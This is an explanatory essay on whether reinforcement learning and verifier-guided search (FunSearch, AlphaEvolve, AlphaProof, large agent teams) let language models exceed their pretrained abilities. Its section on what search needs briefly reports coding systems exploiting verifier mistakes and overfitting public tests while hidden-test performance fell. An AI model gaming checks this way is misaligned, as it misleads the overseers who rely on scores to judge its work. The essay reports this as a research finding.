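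In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), language models trained on chess by reinforcement learning stopped improving well below the level of human experts. The paper suggests that the models had learned too little about chess in pretraining and that reinforcement learning could not make up for it. This can't be a limit on reinforcement learning in general, because AlphaZero learned chess without any such pretraining, though it had a search procedure and a network designed for board games.

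### When human data helps

The results differ partly because random play reaches a reward sooner in some games than in others. Every game of Go produces a winner, even between two random players, because DeepMind's program ends the game after at most 722 moves and counts the territory. A random player in Minecraft could play for centuries without getting a log. When rewards are this rare, designers can supply human demonstrations, easier starting positions or rewards for intermediate steps, all of which draw on what people know about the game.

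An exact simulator also makes it easier to do without human data. AlphaGo Zero could search ahead because its simulator gave the exact result of each move, and its rating was more than 2,000 points lower without search. The simulator also let it practise quickly, at an average of about 19 games per second in its first run. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play as many games as that whole run.

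The better starting point can depend on how much computing power is available for training. The Go player trained on human data was ahead at first, so a developer who could train for only a few hours might have concluded that imitation was best. When success depends on cooperating with people, more computing power doesn't remove the need for human data, but half an hour of that data may help a lot.

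Karpathy objects that Go is too simple and closed to show how a machine could learn from scratch in the real world. This is a strong objection to using AlphaGo Zero as evidence against pretraining in general. Running a hotel, for example, has no complete set of rules, no fast simulator and no automatic way to score the result, and it depends on pleasing people. Mathematics with a proof checker is closer to Go, since its rules are exact and checking a proof takes little compute, but random symbols almost never form an interesting proof.

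Patel points out that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it was first trained on human games. AlphaGo Master is a clearer example, because it also started from human games and then beat top professionals 60 times without a loss. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 Elo points above Master, which might mean that the human start held Master back a little, but Master still played well above the level of the people it learned from.

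## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the pretrained model

Researchers can use language models to directly test the sampling ceiling, the claim that trial and error can only reinforce what the starting model sometimes produces. They give a model the same problems before and after reinforcement learning and check whether it now solves any that it practically never solved before. Many have done this since early 2025, and at first their results seemed to contradict one another.

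### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human-defined ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). But R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic.
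2. A program rewarded each answer for being correct, and also for keeping to a simple format that separated the reasoning from the final answer.
3. The program scored each answer against its group's average, then divided the score by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.
4. Training changed the weights according to these scores, with a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

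Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one answer of 16 is correct, it gets a score of about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each incorrect one gets −1.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer.

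Nobody demonstrated these habits during reinforcement learning. But people often correct themselves in writing, and the base model already solved nearly one AIME problem in six. R1-Zero might have learned new ways to reason, or just to do more reliably what it could already do occasionally.

### What the mathematics allows

The penalty for moving away from the starting model gives the ceiling an exact form. Suppose training maximises

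expected reward − b × D

where b sets the strength of the penalty. This is the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus's objective, except that D measures the distance from the base model instead of from human play. If p0(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer, the best policy is

p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

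Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the base model answers correctly once in a million attempts. With b at 0.1, the formula multiplies that probability by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling.

| Penalty strength b | Multiplier before rescaling | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | About 10^434 | Practically 100% |

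DeepSeek set the penalty for R1-Zero at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty hardly restricted what the model could eventually learn. An answer would be completely out of reach only if the base model gave it a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't normally do. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also proves that the ideal policy never makes a question harder to solve, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

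But real training has to find correct answers by sampling. R1-Zero went through its questions about 1.6 times, or roughly 26 attempts per question. The chance of seeing a one-in-a-million answer in 26 attempts is 0.0026%, so training almost certainly won't reach the ideal policy for that question unless practice on other questions makes the answer more likely. The experiments therefore need to measure how much practice on some problems helps with others.

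### Base models that catch up

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the chance of success is 1% for one attempt but 92% for 256.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so both scores are 60%. The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but worse for someone who can check 256 answers.

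Real models show a similar pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

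On AIME 2024, the problems solved by a model trained with reinforcement learning were nearly a subset of those its base model solved. In a check of only two problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. These results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly shifted probability between solutions the base model could already produce.

Another experiment got much of the improvement without further training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a sampling method by Aayush Karan and Yilun Du that raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power, much as a low temperature does for single tokens. On one set of mathematics problems, its results came close to those of reinforcement learning.

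By contrast, when Yue's team tested a model fine-tuned to imitate solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it did better than its base model at every k. Wu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning using the same base model and dataset. Given 256 attempts, the model fine-tuned on worked solutions solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six tests, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer on four of them. These networks could learn to solve more problems, but they didn't find the solutions when trained on reward alone.

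*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models give more varied answers than models trained with reinforcement learning, so guessing could help them more.

To check this, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

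### Gains and losses in longer training

Training of Yue's models might also have ended too early. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers argued in *ProRL* that longer training on a wider range of tasks can take a model beyond its starting abilities, especially on tasks where it starts out weak. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They also periodically reset the reference model, which limits how far the trained model can drift, so that the trained model could keep changing. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

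*The Invisible Leash*, a later paper that shares four authors with ProRL, tests ProRL and similar models question by question. Each model got thousands of attempts on most questions, and the table shows how many questions each model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5 billion weights) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
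| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

All six models lost more questions than they gained. They improved mostly in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every question given 2,048 attempts. On another puzzle, counting animals' legs, ProRL did better than its starting model with one attempt but worse with 1,024.

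ProRL was still right that some expansion occurs. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics, where its starting model had more left to learn. Even here, a model that fails a problem 8,192 times may still be able to solve it, because that result is consistent with a success rate as high as one in 2,700.

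The losses must come from the training procedure, because the ideal policy would not have any. A rare correct approach may not appear in a small group of samples, while training keeps strengthening the common ones. Since the model uses the same weights for every question, a habit that helps with most questions can displace one that helps with a few others.

A later study, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), suggests that some of the apparent gains come from models finishing more of their answers before the token limit. It compared 20 trained models with their starting models and separated this effect from two other kinds of improvement, being right more often after finishing and solving new problems. When the limit was tight, most of the change in scores came from finishing more answers. This accounted for all of ProRL's gain on physics problems at the 8,000-token limit used in its training.

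Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of Yang's four tests. Yang used a lenient standard, counting a problem as new if the starting model completed eight attempts and got all of them wrong. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, only 3.5% of the apparent gains were confirmed. However, all 20 starting models had already learned to produce long chains of reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

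### Learning to combine skills

A model might still gain new abilities by combining skills it already has. Lifan Yuan, Hao Peng and colleagues tested this in 2025 with invented functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function did, then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had not seen together, and to solve longer chains than any in its training. Neither training on single functions nor imitating correct solutions to the combined problems had this effect.

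Something similar happens with more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the answer to the first supplies a number for the second. The researchers then tested the models on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model solved 69% of these, compared with 40% after the usual training on separate problems. A 30-billion-weight model solved 78%, compared with 58%.

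Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition*, examined the structure of models' solutions to a task that required combining given numbers into an expression with a particular value. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and used arrangements of operations they had not practised, though some arrangements remained difficult.

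For reinforcement learning to teach a model to combine skills, the training problems have to require combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills became good at each one, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed two together. The model also has to learn the component skills first. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-weight model that had learned the components and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning got 37% on the hardest test, compared with 10% for a model that had only imitated solutions to the combined problems.

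An experiment at Microsoft Research found no sign that reinforcement learning had produced an entirely new strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols so that a small model couldn't rely on the arithmetic it already knew. Some problems required finding the result of applying a list of operations to a starting value, and others required finding the starting value from the result. The researchers taught one model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random.

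All three models began with about 80% accuracy on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the third model solved at least 95% of them because it had learned which strategy suited which problem. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither discovered the other's strategy, though each would have gained a great deal from it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-weight model and at most 1,000 training steps, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might have found the missing strategy.

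### Problems the starting model never solved

Reinforcement learning can also succeed on problems where every early attempt fails, if the reward gives credit for partial progress. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, which the model could not have seen in pretraining.

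A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000. Training with a reward only for complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. The model improved but still produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

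This is the clearest evidence against a fixed sampling ceiling. The partial rewards led the model to programs close enough to a solution that it could find the rest by chance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on a reasoning task, where rewards for each correct step raised accuracy from about 10% to over 90%. But many tasks have no obvious measure of partial progress.

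A few worked solutions can serve the same purpose. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five starting models on competition mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds of training, the model first imitated a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems that it rarely or never solved, then practiced with reinforcement learning.

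### Experiments that control the pretraining data

Nobody knows which skills a commercial model learned from the internet, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning gave it a new ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models entirely on artificial arithmetic story problems that took between two and ten operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely ruled out lucky guesses.

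As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the models' pass@1 but never their pass@128 on problems like those in pretraining. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training helped less when the problems were too easy or too hard.

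This explains much of the disagreement. Competition mathematics is common on the internet, so Yue's team was testing models in an area where they had little new to find after pretraining. The studies that found larger gains mostly used unfamiliar puzzles and invented functions. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise concludes that long training helps most in areas the base model doesn't know well.

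In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in the pretraining data. The pretraining stories in that setting needed only two operations. When the setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems in that setting that needed as many as 20 operations.

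This result counts against the view that pretraining holds a learner back, because the model that gained less from pretraining had the lower ceiling. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* reports a related pattern in models trained on real text, where a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally meant a higher one afterwards. The comparisons by Yue, Wu and Yang don't show that human data caused the limits they found, because none of them included a similar learner that started without human data. A network with random weights would almost certainly solve none of the problems.

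Most of these models were small, and those in the controlled arithmetic experiments had only 100 million weights. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights by reinforcement learning directly from its pretrained state. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while the model kept getting more reliable. The researchers call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". The model also learned from fewer samples than one with 104 billion weights, and reached a higher level of performance.

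By late 2026, few findings supported either extreme position. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that how much the pretrained model limits reinforcement learning depends on that model, the task and the length of training. Ordinary training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable, but often loses some rare solutions. Training on problems slightly too hard for the model can add new solutions.

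### Whether a rare success counts as an ability

Pass@k also doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as having an ability. If k is large enough, a model counts as having almost any ability. An untrained Go network gives some probability to every legal move, so it could in principle produce any game that AlphaGo Zero later played. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new, which is absurd because training took it from random moves to playing better than any human.

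A more useful standard includes the cost of finding the answer. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a solution takes 10 billion tokens on average, which costs $10,000 at a dollar per million tokens. Someone with a proof checker might pay that. Without a way to check answers, nobody could pick out the correct one from a million attempts, so the ability would be useless. Training that makes the model produce the answer reliably gives the user something they did not have before.

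Reliability also makes longer tasks possible, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Even if no individual step is new, the complete solution may be one that the starting model would almost never have produced.

This argument works only if the starting model can sometimes manage each step. Reinforcement learning has done much worse when a problem needs an approach unlike any the model already uses. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. Sun and colleagues tested this with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their trained models often handled harder versions of familiar simulations and combined two kinds of movement, but mostly failed when the solution depended on noticing a special pattern, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

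## How search with a language model finds new results

A language model proposes candidates, a verifier tests them, and the search system uses the successful ones to generate the next round. Because each round builds on the best attempts so far, the search doesn't depend on a one-in-a-million success. A system trained on human text can therefore produce something that no human text contains.

### What each part contributes

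The model's proposals are much more sensible than random changes. When it edits a program, for instance, the result usually still runs. The verifier checks whether a new idea works, which the model can't determine on its own. Some form of memory then stores the successes, either as text in the model's next prompt or as changes to its weights.

The search can work even if most proposals are wrong, because the system discards failures and loses only the computing power it spent on them. Suppose a program draws up a school's exam timetable, and eight students each have two exams at the same time. The verifier counts these clashes, and one in 50 of the model's proposed changes removes a clash. If the system keeps every improvement and asks for a change to the improved version, it needs about 50 proposals per clash, or 400 in all. Removing all eight clashes in a single proposal would take about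 50^8 attempts, because the model would have to make eight helpful changes at once.

| Type of search | Average proposals needed |
|---|---|
| All eight changes in one proposal | 39 trillion |
| One change at a time, keeping improvements | 400 |
| The same, with random edits that help once in a million | 8 million |
| The same, with the model's edits, but changes help only in pairs | 10,000 |
| The model's edits, with a verifier that reports only whether the timetable is perfect | 39 trillion |

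The model can easily make each change, but it would almost never write the final program in a single attempt. The last row shows why selection needs a score. If the verifier can't distinguish seven clashes from eight, the system can't select the improved program.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early system of this kind. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem. Each point in this problem has n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set of points in which no three add up to zero in every coordinate, where 3 and 6 count as zero. With two coordinates there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). If (2,2) were added, this would no longer be a cap set, because (0,0) + (1,1)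 + (2,2) = (3,3).

Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only for up to six coordinates. With eight, there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them.

The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the allowed point with the highest priority. The language model had to write only the function that assigns the priorities. The first version gave every point the same priority, and each round then had four steps:

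1. FunSearch picked two earlier functions from its database, favouring short ones with high scores, and put them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one last.
2. The model wrote version 2. This was Codey, a Google coding model whose weights stayed fixed throughout.
3. The verifier ran the whole program with the new function and counted the points in the resulting cap set.
4. FunSearch stored the function with its score, unless it had crashed, run out of time or produced an invalid set.

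FunSearch divided its database into several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best function from a surviving island. This kept a line of ideas that had stopped improving from using up the whole search.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points after about a million proposals, but only four of 140 runs reached that size. The winning function set each point's priority partly by whether the numbers at matching positions from its two ends were equal. The researchers simplified the function by hand and obtained an explicit description of the set.

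The researchers measured what each part of FunSearch contributed on a related problem, finding a particular collection of 3,003 vectors that mathematicians can use to build cap sets in higher dimensions. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the full system found the complete collection in two of five runs. It never found the complete collection when the researchers always gave the model the original program instead of the best ones so far. A version that replaced the model with random edits also never found it. That version's best run was at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs, even though the researchers had designed the edits with some of FunSearch's best solutions in mind.

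The patterns the model learned from human code probably helped. On a smaller version of the problem, three of five runs found a complete collection, and all three collections were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of the possible ones are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this happened because the search favored short programs and the model tended to write code the way people do. They noticed the symmetry and restricted the next search to symmetric collections, which led to a better result on how fast cap sets grow with the number of coordinates. The same patterns could have slowed the search on a problem whose best solutions are irregular.

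### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare it with FunSearch.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a proposal | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Up to hours on many processors |
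| Benefit from a stronger language model | None | Better results |

An AlphaEvolve prompt contains the program to improve and several earlier ones, with their scores. It can also include equations or research papers. The model replies with edits that replace pieces of the code. AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. It tests each new program on easy cases first, so it can reject most bad ones with little computation. Its database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best, because a program that is slightly worse now may be easier to improve later.

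AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method for real or complex numbers that took fewer than 49 and could also be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method, which uses complex numbers, was the first to do both.

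AlphaEvolve found the 48-step procedure by improving a program that searches for such procedures by gradient descent, starting from a standard version of the program. The verifier ran each new version from many random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved them. The second measure gave partial credit, so a program that reached 49 multiplications in 30% of its runs beat one that did so in 10%. The verifier also rounded the numbers in each procedure to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the procedure was exact.

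In one series of improvements, 15 rounds of edits changed how the search program chose its starting values, added random noise to help it explore, and penalised numbers far from whole or half numbers. If one proposal in 50 had helped, as in the timetable example, finding the 15 improvements one at a time would have taken about 750 proposals, and finding all 15 at once would have taken about 3 × 10^25.

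When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model or always gave the model the original program, the results on matrix multiplication got significantly worse. They also got worse without background information in the prompt. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested what the model learns from earlier programs in an AlphaEvolve-style system. Hiding the programs' scores made little difference as long as the model saw the best programs, but showing it randomly chosen programs made performance collapse, even with the scores visible. The verifier therefore helps mainly by selecting good examples, from which the model picks up useful patterns through in-context learning.

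The starting model was enough for a wide range of problems. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Terence Tao and three colleagues later applied it to 67 problems, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes using it to find structures that led to new results about which problems are hard for computers.

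Many improvements from such systems are less inventive than the matrix result. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four similar systems. In mathematics, the winning program was typically six edits from the starting one, and most of the other rounds led to dead ends. Much of the search went into adjusting numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

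### AlphaProof and practice on easier variants

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve pass on their successes through prompts. DeepMind's AlphaProof stores them in its weights, as AlphaZero does. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe three stages of training:

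1. A network with 3 billion weights learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 single steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
3. It practised on about 80 million formal problems. A Gemini model had produced these by translating about 1 million problems from ordinary language, often in several versions.

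Silver and Sutton's figures for AlphaProof (100,000 human proofs and 100 million generated ones) count whole proofs, so they aren't directly comparable with these numbers of steps and problems.

The network suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search uses both to decide which steps to try in Lean. Each step subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. AlphaProof then trains on the proofs it has found. It also tries to disprove statements, so even bad translations are useful. If the translator leaves out a condition and makes a true theorem false, AlphaProof can practise by refuting the false version.

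AlphaProof depended on human data both for its starting weights and for the problems it trained on. In Go, self-play can reach any position from the empty board, but mathematics has no equivalent starting point, so the researchers needed a large supply of problems that people had already written. They also call the first stage, pretraining, essential because there are so few formal proofs to learn from.

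For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the original problem and trains on them before trying the original again. It can produce millions of variants, some easier and some more general. Rute (2024) reports examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in an interview, such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit.

The table shows how results improved with more computation per problem, measured by how long one of Google's AI processors would need to do it. The first set of problems comes from past International Mathematical Olympiads, excluding geometry, and the second from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

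| Computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, and the combined score was one point short of a gold medal.

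Some of these problems required an answer as well as a proof. A Gemini model generated hundreds of possible answers for them, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because a proof is either valid or not, and it was unclear how to give partial credit. AlphaProof partly gets around this by learning to estimate how close it is to finishing a proof. Variants of a problem also give it successes to learn from before it can solve the original.

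### Large teams of agents

In September 2026, OpenAI ran a much less rigid search with an unreleased general model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The groups worked on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that this could happen and others that it couldn't. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

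OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.

The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or very roughly 13 million tokens per agent. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

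The fluid without viscosity served as an easier variant of the problem, much like the ones AlphaProof trains on, and the separate groups worked somewhat like FunSearch's islands. But FunSearch followed fixed rules, while OpenAI's staff chose where to move the agents and when to share ideas between groups.

OpenAI's account leaves out how the agents divided the work and how they judged partial results before the final check in Lean. They presumably ran calculations and criticised one another's arguments. If so, the model's own judgement acted as an imperfect verifier during the search. OpenAI also gives no comparison with a smaller team, and it switched partway through to a version of the model with more training. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the success came from using thousands of agents and how much from the better model.

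### What the search needs

A search that depends on occasional success needs fast tests. If each test were a laboratory experiment that took a day, a million proposals would take over 2,700 years to test one after another. A stronger model needs fewer proposals, but even 5,000 would take almost 14 years. Novikov and colleagues limited AlphaEvolve to problems that a computer can score, which excludes experiments that people have to carry out by hand.

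The verifier must also be very reliable, because correct proposals are rare. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct one but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it would accept 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so more than 90% of the accepted proposals would be wrong. A search can make this worse by finding programs that exploit the verifier's mistakes. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for coding contests on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. In one case, a program's score rose on the public tests while its contest rating on the hidden ones fell by 1,610 points.

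People often have to design the score, which can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

A good score must reward progress as well as success, but some problems offer few small improvements to reward. In the timetable example, the search took 25 times as long when changes had to be made in pairs. If all eight changes had to be made at once, keeping the best version would not help. Easier variants of a problem can provide intermediate steps, but someone or something has to find variants whose solutions help with the original.

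Finally, the system has to write its candidates in a form the verifier can test. FunSearch's researchers chose the priority function as the part to improve, and experts translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof couldn't attempt the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked some of the necessary material. Hubert and colleagues expect a similar difficulty in research mathematics, where progress often requires adding new concepts to the library as well as proving theorems with existing ones.

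## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show about the ceiling

In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs "cannot be captured by existing human data". This is true in the sense that nobody's writing contains a theorem that nobody has proved. But it implies a ceiling only if systems that start from human data can't reach such theorems, and they now have. By December 2026, systems built on pretrained language models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and solved or advanced hundreds of less famous questions. It is harder to tell how new the ideas in these proofs are, and the best evidence is specialists' assessments of them.

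### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smooth flow to blow up, meaning that its speed somewhere becomes infinite within a finite time. A flow could blow up if a swirl repeatedly shrank to half its size while its speed doubled. Under the natural scaling of the equations, each stage would last a quarter as long as the one before. If the first stage took one second, infinitely many stages would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and by then the speed would have grown without bound. The hard part is to show that friction doesn't smooth the swirl out first.

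One version of the problem allows an outside force to stir the fluid, as long as the force is smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain, had worked on this version for several years. Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start with a broad flow and add a small, fine ripple, which the broad flow amplifies until the ripple dominates. They then add an even finer ripple, and so on without end. Each ripple needs a little extra force.

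The extra forces can add up to a force that is not smooth. Suppose the force for one layer has k waves per metre and a height of 1/k². Taking a rate of change multiplies the size by about k, so the slope is about 1/k, the slope's rate of change is about 1, and the rate of change of that is about k. Since k grows from layer to layer, this last quantity has no upper limit. For the total force to be smooth, the heights must shrink faster than any power of 1/k, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed that.

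AI systems supplied the missing step. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used several language models to find a variant of the method that works with a smooth force for three related sets of equations, including the Euler equations for fluids without friction. OpenAI's 10,000 agents then produced a proof for Navier–Stokes itself, and another model checked it in Lean.

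Specialists trace the main idea to the earlier human work. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Tao (2026) said Buckmaster and Alpöge's results advanced one of the major promising approaches. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from the pair's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this, according to Scientific American. In either case, the strategy was already in published papers.

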